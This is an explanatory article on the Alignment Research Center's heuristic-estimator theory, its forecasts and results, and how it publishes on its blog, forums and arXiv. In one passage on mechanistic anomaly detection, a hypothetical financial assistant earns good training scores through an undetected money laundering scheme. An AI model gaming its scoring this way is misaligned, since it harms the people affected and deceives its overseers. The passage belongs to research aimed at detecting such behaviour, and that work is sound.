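# How the Alignment Research Center publishes theory in progress

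## What ARC studies and where it publishes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that researches AI alignment, the problem of making machine learning systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers look for mathematical ways to predict what a neural network will do from its internals, without running it on many inputs and observing the outputs. Most of the work is theory, and ARC publishes much of it before it is finished. A result may first appear as a post on ARC's blog, with copies on two discussion forums, and may not appear in a technical paper until months later, if at all.

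Paul Christiano founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he contributed foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later worked for the US government on testing advanced models. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he announced that he was back as executive director and that Jacob Hilton was staying on as vice president of research. On 16 November 2026, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of ARC and mentioned that he had recently joined OpenAI's board. ARC's former evaluations group, ARC Evals, tested models such as GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities and is now a separate organization called METR.

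Christiano's plan for ARC is to find explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and then train the network against those predictions. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not too much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the labor of ARC's researchers obsolete.

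The agenda grew out of a problem that ARC named eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of its first report in December 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains the problem with a model that predicts camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict footage that looks normal, even though its internals carry the information that the footage is false. The problem is how to extract that information. One approach is to ask whether the model predicts normal footage through its usual mechanism or through a different one that happens to give the same output. For that, ARC needed a precise notion of an explanation that falls short of a proof, and it started from a way of reasoning that mathematicians already used.

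### The presumption of independence

Suppose someone wants the average value of a product XY and knows the averages of X and Y but nothing about how the two are related. A natural default is to multiply the averages:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

Here E is the expected value, or average. The equation is exact when X and Y are uncorrelated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named this default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and made it the starting point of ARC's theory. They stress that the idea is not new and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it.

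Their main example is the count of twin primes, primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate. Presuming that the two events are independent gives (1/ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. One can then refine this estimate by noticing that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for other small divisors lowers the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

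The same reasoning fails completely for pairs x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes, and infinitely many in all, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A guess based on the presumption of independence stands until somebody points out a connection between the quantities, and nobody can tell from the guess alone that a connection is missing.

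Another of their examples is closer to the neural network case. SHA-256 is a fixed circuit that scrambles its input into 256 output bits, and the question is whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. There are too many inputs to try them all, but the circuit's structure allows an estimate without any test runs. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

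Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. Their paper is about the lack of a formal standard for such arguments, and they warned against taking the figure too seriously because without such a standard they had no good check on their own bias.

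### Heuristic estimators

Proofs can already be checked by a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "undecided". A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that does the corresponding job for arguments weaker than proofs. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of formal arguments π about Y, and returns a best guess of Y's value, which ARC now writes as G(Y | π). It always returns a number, even when the set is empty. A proof checker needs only one proof, but a heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments because there can always be a counterargument to a heuristic argument, and the estimate has to combine the two. The estimator only works out what the arguments it receives imply and does not search for new ones.

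ARC researcher Eric Neyman gave a small example in the center's *Research update* of October 2024, in which an estimator estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no arguments, each of the twenty digits could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. If the estimator is then given, as an argument, a computation showing that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate should become 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second computation shows that the digit for √102 is 4, which returns the estimate to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. With all twenty computations, the estimator has the exact answer, 78.

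In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu had no such program to offer. They listed six properties that a good one should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If there is a proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
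- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate alone.
- So does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

Simple candidates break even these modest-looking requirements. One candidate in the paper estimates a quantity as the midpoint of its proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but are defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint rule then gives ½ for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates sum to 2, but the products themselves always sum to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

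The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and did not think the six would be enough to make an estimator reasonable. They could state the irrelevance and independence conditions only informally. Making those conditions precise would require defining when an argument is relevant to a quantity, which is a large part of what the estimator was supposed to determine.

They also left out a property that a reader might expect, that each valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth. That property fails in the square root example, where the correct digit of √101 moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true value of 78.

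The paper left open whether there is a heuristic estimator that accepts the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence and rejects spurious arguments. It suggested looking for one in the setting of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. An appendix contains one attempt, called cumulant propagation, which behaves badly in some cases, though ARC returned to the method in 2026. Two years after the first paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further condition, that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but it also left the main question open.

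### Where the work appears

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* appeared on arXiv, the server where researchers in mathematics and computing post papers, on 12 November 2022. Eight days later, Jenner (2022) announced it on the Alignment Forum in *ARC paper*, which he opened by saying that he had nothing to do with the paper and was giving his own view. He summarized it, noted that its 60 pages contain almost nothing explicit about alignment outside one appendix, and advised anyone who had not read ARC's first report to start there. ARC's own announcement, a short blog post also titled *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, consists mostly of the abstract and ends with links to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for comments.

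The blog is still ARC's main outlet, and discussion happens on the forum copies. Michael Winer's June 2026 overview for ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ends with the line "Cross-postings for comments: LessWrong, Alignment Forum". LessWrong is a general forum on reasoning and AI, while the Alignment Forum is for technical alignment research. The Alignment Forum launched under its current name in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*.

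ARC posts its full technical papers on arXiv. The most recent large one is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network. ARC has also published less formally, releasing its 2021 report on latent knowledge as a shared Google document. It has run contests too, first for ideas on that report and then, in 2023, for solutions to problems about filling in incomplete matrices. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve ARC's estimation algorithms, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for the later rounds.

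Most of these channels have no peer review. When authors submit a paper to a journal or a selective conference, an editor sends it to a few specialists, who are supposed to read all of it, look for errors and gaps, and recommend for or against publication. The authors have to respond to their comments. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they do not referee it. Peer review is slow, referees miss mistakes, and a preprint can be sound without it, but it gives an author at least one qualified reader with a duty to go through the argument.

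Forum readers choose what to read, and nobody is obliged to review a post. Comments arrive within hours and in public, and a good one can save months of work. But the number of comments varies widely among the posts collected on LessWrong's page about the organization, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The 2021 report drew 90 comments and the matrix prizes 52, while Jenner's post on the 2022 paper drew 2 and the post on ARC's first empirical paper drew none. These counts don't measure the quality of the comments, but a technical post can evidently get almost no response.

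### The main posts from 2022 to 2026

The table sorts ARC's main posts by kind. Most of the exact dates come from the LessWrong copies. A few rows have only approximate dates because ARC's blog archive lists posts in order but without dates. Jenner's post is included because it served as the forum announcement. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) is included because it refers readers of ARC's own blog to a critical series by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher.

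| Kind | Post | Date | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion to a paper | Jenner on the presumption of independence | 20 Nov 2022 | Before (12 Nov 2022) |
| Companion to a paper | Post on *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* | By mid-Sept 2024 | Before |
| Companion to a paper | *Research update* on iterated expectations | Oct 2024 | Before (4 Oct 2024) |
| Companion to a paper | *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* | 18 Oct 2024 | Before |
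| Interim result | *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* | 13 Sept 2024 | After, on a narrower problem (Oct 2024) |
| Interim result | *Competing with sampling* | 18 Nov 2025 | After, on wide random networks (May 2026) |
| Conjecture | Neyman's post on the no-coincidence principle | Early 2025 | None at the time |
| Overview of the agenda | *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* | 23 Oct 2024 | None |
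| Overview of the agenda | Hilton, pointing to Matolcsi's criticism | 3 May 2025 | None |
| Overview of the agenda | *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* | 9 June 2026 | None |
| Overview of the agenda | *Returning to ARC* | 2026 | None |
| Call for outside solutions | Results of the latent knowledge prize | 9 Mar 2022 | None; the 2021 report came before |
| Call for outside solutions | *Prizes for matrix completion problems* | 3 May 2023 | None at the time |
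| Call for outside solutions | White-Box Estimation Challenge | May or June 2026 | Before (May 2026) |

In the companion rows with two known dates, the post appeared about a week after its paper, so forum readers could already read the full argument. For the two interim results, readers had to judge the tail-risk post for about a month, and the sampling post for about six months, without the later paper. The overviews have no corresponding papers, although they are where ARC explains the purpose of all its technical work.

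The blog is also no longer a complete record. On 12 November 2026, its newest post was Winer's overview from June. Christiano's announcement of his return, which included his odds for the whole program, was on LessWrong but not in the blog's list of posts.

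## The 2024 update on estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 blog post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided ARC's plan into three steps: formally defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for a model's important behaviors, and checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happens because of a given explanation. The author thought all three were very difficult, but expected "significant progress over the next six months" on the first and third. The author considered finding explanations the main technical risk because there was no simple story about why it should be possible.

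The definition mattered most at that stage. With a formal definition and a program that verifies explanations, finding an explanation becomes a search problem, and ARC hoped to run the search while training the model. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, also from 2022, describes its attempt to build the definition from heuristic arguments.

Any six-month period starting in 2022 would have ended by mid-2023. ARC's next paper on the definition, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, came out in October 2024, and a blog post about it followed a week later. The paper's main result is negative. It considers two ways of making one intuitive requirement precise and finds both inadequate.

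### Estimating a later estimate

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* listed properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but did not provide an estimator that has them. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) studied two of these properties for Boolean circuits, namely that estimates should add up and that they should respect proofs. An algorithm can satisfy both by listing every constraint they place on the estimates and solving for numbers that meet all of them. But its estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument, so the two properties don't rule out unreasonable estimators.

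Christiano and colleagues looked for a further property and took the idea from probability theory. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow, after reading a report, should raise it today. By analogy, a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors, a requirement that they call the principle of unpredictable errors. Their first formal version is iterated estimation:

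G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π′ is part of Π

Here Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a subset of it. The inner G is the estimate of Y from all the arguments. The outer G predicts that estimate from Π′ alone. The equation requires this prediction to equal the estimate of Y from Π′.

In the square root example, an estimator that has the digit of √101 puts the sum at 90.5. If asked what its estimate will be once it also has the digit of √102, it should answer 90.5 again. The estimate will fall to 90, but nothing in the first computation indicates this, and the estimator is not allowed to compute the second digit to answer the question.

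The paper also defines a related but stronger property, error orthogonality. It requires that the error in one estimate be uncorrelated, as far as the estimator can tell, with its estimate of any other quantity from the same arguments or fewer. If the estimate of X ran high whenever the estimate of Y was too low, adding a little of the X estimate to the Y estimate would improve it, and a good estimator should already have made that correction. The restriction to the same arguments or fewer is necessary because an estimate made with more arguments can be evidence of an error. For example, an estimator with no arguments puts the square root sum at 90, and learning that √101 has a high digit is evidence that 90 is too low.

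Christiano and colleagues found both properties appealing but raised two objections to using them. The first was that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by a trick. It could recognize any expression of the form G(Y | Π), ignore the extra arguments, compute G(Y | Π′) and return the result, without getting better at anything else. They did not know whether the trick would still work in an estimator that also had to respect proofs.

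The other objection is that the properties give a designer little to work with. Someone building an estimator would like to know what it should return for simple inputs, such as a short sum or a small circuit. But even the simplest equation that follows from either property includes the estimator's own code in the expression to be estimated, and nobody has written that code yet.

### Zero average error

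To get rid of the nested G, the authors replaced the outer one with an ordinary average over many expressions. They fix a probability distribution D from which the expressions come, choose some easily computed quantity X as a predictor, and require

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0

where the average runs over expressions Y drawn from D. They call an estimator that meets this condition X-accurate. When X is the constant 1, the condition is that the errors average out to zero. For other predictors, it means that adding any multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it. When X is the estimate itself, the estimator is self-accurate, and multiplying all its estimates by a constant would not help either.

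One of their examples uses expressions of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ ignores the first term, so its error is 2c₁. This error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimates, so the estimator passes two of the tests. It fails for the predictor c₁, because the average of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2. Adding 2c₁ to the estimator eliminates the error.

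Linear regression, the standard method of fitting a weighted sum of predictors to a target, always passes these tests for the predictors it uses. It therefore seemed to offer a general way to merge arguments, by using regression to weight and combine rough estimates from each argument. The authors tried this on two problems that are easy to state but hard to compute.

### Combining two partial sums

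The first problem is to find the average product of several normal variables with mean zero, given the covariance of each pair, which measures how the two vary together. Writing C₁₂ for the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, and so on, the answer for four variables is

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

The sum has one term for each way of splitting the four variables into pairs. Six variables have 15 such pairings, eight have 105, and twenty have more than 650 million, so adding up all the terms soon becomes impractical. Some large groups of terms are still quick to compute. With eight variables, multiplying the three-term sum for variables 1 to 4 by the three-term sum for variables 5 to 8 covers nine of the 105 pairings at once. Partial sums like this one are natural heuristic arguments, and an estimator ought to be able to combine two of them.

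Suppose that, in the four-variable case, one partial sum contains the first two terms above and another contains the last two. Adding the two sums would count C₁₃C₂₄ twice. When the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, as in the paper, regression gives each partial sum a weight of 2/3. In general, the weights depend on how many pairings each sum contains and how many the sums share, and both weights equal 1 only if the sums share none.

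With four variables, the shared term is easy to see. For large partial sums, Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared pairings is at least as hard as 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof turns any such list into two partial sums, one with a pairing for every possible choice of values and the other with the pairings that satisfy each condition taken separately. The pairings they share correspond exactly to the solutions, so anyone who could compute the regression weights could also tell whether a solution exists.

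The theorem covers weighted sums with exact weights. The authors could not rule out a more complicated way of merging the two estimates, though they conjecture that no efficient one is accurate. Approximate weights can sometimes be found by drawing random pairings from one sum and checking how often they also belong to the other. They proved that this works in reasonable time unless the sums overlap too strongly, as two enormous sums that differ by a single pairing would.

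A hardness proof of this kind shows only that the worst cases are hard, and most pairs of partial sums that a person would write down may be easy to merge. But ARC wants an estimator that can handle any arguments it receives, so ARC cannot ignore the hard cases.

### Four estimates of one permanent

The second problem is the permanent of a square matrix. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products over all possible choices. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) there are two choices, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The number of products grows so fast that exact computation is impractical for large matrices.

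The presumption of independence suggests several shortcuts, each of which replaces the entries in the products with averages.

| Estimate | Which averages it uses | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row sum | The average of each row | 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Column sum | The average of each column | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| Matrix sum | The average of the whole matrix, squared | 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 | 12.5 |
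| Row × column ÷ matrix | All of the above | 10.5 × 12 ÷ 12.5 | 10.08 |

The estimate in the last row comes closest. It corrects the matrix-sum estimate, which ignores the rule that the chosen entries must lie in different rows and different columns. Taking only the rows into account changes 12.5 to 10.5, a factor of 0.84. Taking only the columns into account changes it to 12, a factor of 0.96. Applying both corrections gives 12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.08.

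This estimator nevertheless fails the accuracy test, which is a condition about adding corrections, whereas the estimator multiplies them. The sixteen two-by-two matrices of zeros and ones show the failure. Their permanents average 0.5, but the estimates average about 0.41, if the estimate for the all-zero matrix, where the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, is counted as 0. The errors don't average to zero, so the estimator isn't accurate even for the constant predictor. Scaling every estimate up to fix the average would make the estimate wrong for the matrix of four ones, where the formula gives the correct answer, 2. The problem is worse with normally distributed entries, because they can sum to zero and the formula then divides by zero.

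Regression does produce an accurate combination. For two-by-two matrices with standard normal entries, it adds the row and column estimates, subtracts the matrix-sum estimate and adds ½, which gives 10.5 in the example. But the subtraction can lead to impossible estimates for other matrices. If a three-by-three matrix has a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the matrix-sum estimate is slightly positive, so the regression estimate is negative, even though a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

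Christiano and colleagues do not object to the negative estimate by itself, since an estimator may start out wrong. But they expect an argument that points out the mistake to be able to correct it, and they found no natural correction that preserved accuracy. Their best alternative was an estimator that switches to a fixed constant whenever all the entries are nonnegative, which discards the row, column and matrix estimates in the cases where they are most useful.

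They concluded that accuracy was the wrong requirement. The estimator that passes the test gives negative estimates, which are an obvious mistake. This counts against the other possible reading, that the multiplying estimator is biased and the test correctly detected the bias.

The authors also objected that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. They called this perhaps the greatest limitation of the approach, and no better algorithm would remove it. Regression weights that suit normally distributed entries would generally be wrong for entries with a different distribution. A heuristic estimator is supposed to estimate the value of a given expression from the arguments it has, without information about the population the expression came from.

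### The forecast after two years

The principle of unpredictable errors therefore still had no satisfactory formal version in October 2024, and ARC had no definition of a good estimator. The 2022 forecast did not define "significant progress". Ruling out two plausible definitions was progress of a sort, as was Neyman's algorithm for circuits, but neither gave ARC the formal notion of explanation that would have made the search for explanations a well-posed problem.

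ARC had a recipe for checking individual cases, but every step required an estimator it didn't have. The recipe starts with a set of arguments that explains why a model's loss, the error score that training pushes down, is low on average in training. Using only those arguments, the estimator then estimates the loss on a new input. If the estimate is high but the real loss is low, the model must be doing well for some other reason, and the input is flagged as a mechanistic anomaly. In ARC's example, a financial assistant earned good scores in training through sound decisions, but now earns one through a money laundering scheme that the scoring doesn't detect.

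On the public record, the forecast was too optimistic. Neither the 2024 paper nor the post mentions the forecast. In 2025 Neyman wrote on the Alignment Research Center blog that the year's progress was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022, which is consistent with slower progress in between.

### The paper, the post and the delay

The post is mostly a faithful abridgment of the paper, with the same definitions and the same two test problems. Near the top, the authors say that they reject accuracy and leave the question open, which makes it clear that ARC had not found its estimator.

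In the post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also disclosed that most of the work dated from 2023. In 2024 it had mostly pursued a different approach, which it had not yet written up in detail because the approach was still in development. The only comparable hint in the paper is that, according to a footnote, Christiano did his part at ARC before April 2024.

Both documents describe the new approach, activation modeling, which involves building a statistical model of the values inside a network, layer by layer, and using it to answer questions about the network's behavior. The paper gives more detail on the two things ARC still needed, a class of models rich enough to explain any behavior and a training objective that would reliably pick out a good explanation. Activation modeling was a step toward the work on matching sampling that ARC announced in 2025.

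ARC's post omits a second obstacle to building an estimator, which is cherry-picked arguments. If a sum has many positive and many negative terms, someone could submit an argument that computes only the positive ones, and it is unclear whether the estimator should accept that argument as given or detect the selection. The post also doesn't mention the code for the permanent experiments, which the paper links to. The most serious omission is the objection about the arbitrary distribution. Without it, a reader could suppose that accuracy failed only because the weights are hard to compute and one attractive estimator didn't fit.

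The paper appeared at least nine months after most of the research was done. Part of the work was public sooner, because Neyman posted his thesis in March 2024 and its ninth chapter discusses iterated estimation. But researchers interested in ARC's agenda would have had to look for it there, in a long work on a broader subject. A negative result is most useful to people who are about to try the same thing, and ARC itself had moved on by the time this one appeared with its proofs. The wait did allow the paper to include more than a quick note would have, such as the hardness theorem and the analysis of approximate weights.

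The LessWrong copy of the post drew two comments, a question and a reply. Near the top, the post gives a simplified version of the principle, G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0, with the same arguments inside and outside. The reader asked whether the inner estimate should use a larger set of arguments, since otherwise the equation seemed to express only a kind of self-knowledge. The person who replied agreed and pointed to the full definition further down. The question also applies to the paper's abstract, which has the same simplification. Neither comment discussed the hardness result or the permanent, or proposed another way to formalize the principle.

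## Results announced in 2025 and what followed in 2026

ARC lacked a definition of a good estimator, and in November 2025 its post *Competing with sampling* set a benchmark instead. An estimator meets the benchmark if it does at least as well as the obvious alternative of running the system on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The post also announced several algorithms that met this standard or came close. ARC described the results as "not yet ready for publication" and hoped to have them ready "in the coming months".

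### The matching sampling principle

ARC intends to apply its work to estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a detector labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and developers want to train the model until the catastrophic label is extremely unlikely. They need to know how likely it is, but sampling gives them almost no information about events too rare to appear in the sample.

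In the post's example, the label applies only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the internals of the model and the detector that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 × 10⁶ runs in total, and multiply the results. This shortcut depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

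The matching sampling principle generalizes from such cases. In its first version, it holds that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting of M's parameters has a short explanation π, such that for every error tolerance ε:

- G runs in time of order Time(M)/ε², where Time(M) is the time for one run of M;
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M's output;
- G is mechanistic.

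The time limit and the error limit match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. With ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. An explanation is "short" if it is not much longer than the list of parameters.

ARC uses "mechanistic" to exclude sampling but has no formal definition of the term. The post illustrates the idea with a network that has n-bit inputs and an explanation suggesting that its average output is 0. An estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ. It would count the hundred known outputs and keep the average of 0 for the other inputs, because there is no structural reason to assume that they are similar. The post's rule of thumb was that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, but Winer's June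 2026 overview for ARC allowed an estimator to choose at random which parts of a system to examine, provided it doesn't assume that the unexamined parts resemble them.

ARC argues that such a method should keep up with sampling because any difference sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling detects the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can include this. If only ten of the bits matter and the 49% is an accident, the explanation can specify those ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. This makes the principle plausible for circuits with either kind of cause, but the general claim is an intuition that ARC has not proved.

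The post presents this version of the principle as a first attempt and then shows why it fails. Nothing stops the explanation from containing the answer. If π is simply the network's average output, G can copy it and satisfy the time and error limits without any information about the network's structure. ARC's repair was to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must now estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error must satisfy

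E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

The explanation cannot depend on the context c, and there are far too many contexts for it to list an answer for each. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts because c could encode an arbitrary computer program, and no explanation written in advance could cover the worst context. A finished paper would probably have given only the repaired statement, but readers of the post also learn why it includes c.

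Even the repaired principle is only a claim that an explanation exists. ARC therefore added a version in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If that doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider it a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

### What became of the announced results

| Problem | November 2025 | November 2026 |
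|---|---|---|
| Average output of a wide random network | Algorithm, tests and a proof sketch | Paper with proofs and a larger speed-up |
| Intersection of random halfspaces | Solved, details to come | Internal notes released |
| Random satisfiability formulas | Solved, details to come | Internal notes released |
| Permanent with random entries of 1 or −1 | Solved, details to come | Described by ARC as trivial |
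| Two-layer network with a trained second layer | "Substantial progress" | No further post on ARC's blog |

### Cumulant propagation in random networks

The random-network result came out in May 2026 as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each network has n neurons per layer and random, normally distributed weights. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and its estimates must be accurate for that network, so knowing how random networks behave on average is not enough.

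Its method, cumulant propagation, goes back to an appendix of the 2022 paper. Cumulants are statistics that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works through the network as follows:

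1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs: every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and the rest are 0.
2. It multiplies by the layer's weight matrix W. This step is exact for the cumulants it tracks. A vector of means μ becomes Wμ, a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and higher orders follow the same pattern.
3. It applies the activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it has to approximate. It expands ReLU as a series of polynomials suited to each neuron's current mean and variance, and drops the terms that matter least.
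4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer, applies the last weight matrix, and returns the means of the outputs.

If two neurons are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, the leading term of the series gives their covariance after ReLU as 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025, and the next term adds only 0.0008. In a wide network the covariances between different neurons are small, of order 1/√n, so dropping the later terms causes little error. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink with width. The leading term gives a variance after ReLU of 0.25, whereas the correct value is about 0.34.

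The algorithm therefore separately handles terms that involve the same neuron more than once. Without this correction and a related one for odd orders, the error no longer fell as the network got wider, and the algorithm did worse than sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the blog post about the paper, ARC discovered these details only because it had made beating sampling its goal. Its earlier search for a definition had evidently not led to them.

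If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. For K of 3 or more, the paper also gives a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants, which makes the algorithm about n times faster. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs time of order n²/ε², while the improved algorithm needs time of order n/ε². This result is stronger than the claim in ARC's 2025 post, which was only to be competitive with sampling.

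The 2025 problem statement gave ReLU as an example of an activation function, but the theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The authors believe they could extend the proofs with more effort. The theorems also assume a fixed depth, and the n-fold speed-up applies only when the required error is small, at most of order 1/n².

The experiments did use ReLU. The reference values came from running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the paper's best algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same error with less than 1/100 as many floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With 8, the algorithm fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

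The paper conjectures that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. FLOP counts also make the method look faster than it is. ARC acknowledged that it often takes longer than sampling in clock time, because nobody has seriously optimized the code for real hardware.

The results for rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. The authors replaced the last activation with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, so the average output became a small probability. With a budget comparable to 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Their algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower.

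These results all concern untrained networks with random weights. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low orders would miss them. Using the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be to update the estimator after each step of training.

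### Halfspaces, formulas and permanents

A halfspace is everything on one side of a plane through the origin, or of its higher-dimensional equivalent. Given many random halfspaces, the 2025 method estimates what fraction of all directions lies in every one of them. It starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies in one halfspace at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the best low-degree polynomial approximation to keep the calculation manageable. The same approach estimates what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfies a random logical formula.

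About six months after the announcement, ARC released the details as four sets of internal notes by Hilton, Wilson Wu and Winer, rather than in the form it had planned. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* said that ARC hoped to write a paper but "may not get around to this for some time". The notes explain how to decide what to keep at each simplification. The useful parts of the product so far are those most likely to affect the final average once the remaining factors are multiplied in, and the known distribution of those factors can be used to identify them. For halfspaces and for formulas with three variables per condition, the methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

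The result for the permanent, on which the 2024 accuracy tests had also failed, turned out to be less impressive. The 2025 post's summary listed "the permanent of a random matrix" among the problems the method could handle, and the post later specified that the entries were 1 or −1. The 2026 post calls it "trivial" to match sampling in that case, because the products that make up the permanent are uncorrelated.

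For example, the permanent of a 10-by-10 matrix with random entries of 1 or −1 is the sum of 3,628,800 products, each equal to 1 or −1. The natural guess for the average product is 0, which uses no information about the particular matrix and has an expected squared error of 1/3,628,800. Sampling would need about 3.6 million random products to be as accurate.

When entries are 0 or 1, two products that share entries tend to equal 1 together, so an estimator must account for this correlation. ARC reported that its method still performed worse than sampling in this case. The 2025 claim was true, but presenting it beside the halfspace result made it look like much stronger evidence for the method than it was.

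### The trained second layer

Only one of the announced problems involved training. Its network has a very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights, and training sets the second layer's weights. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable because the trained weights may make the high-order cumulants the largest.

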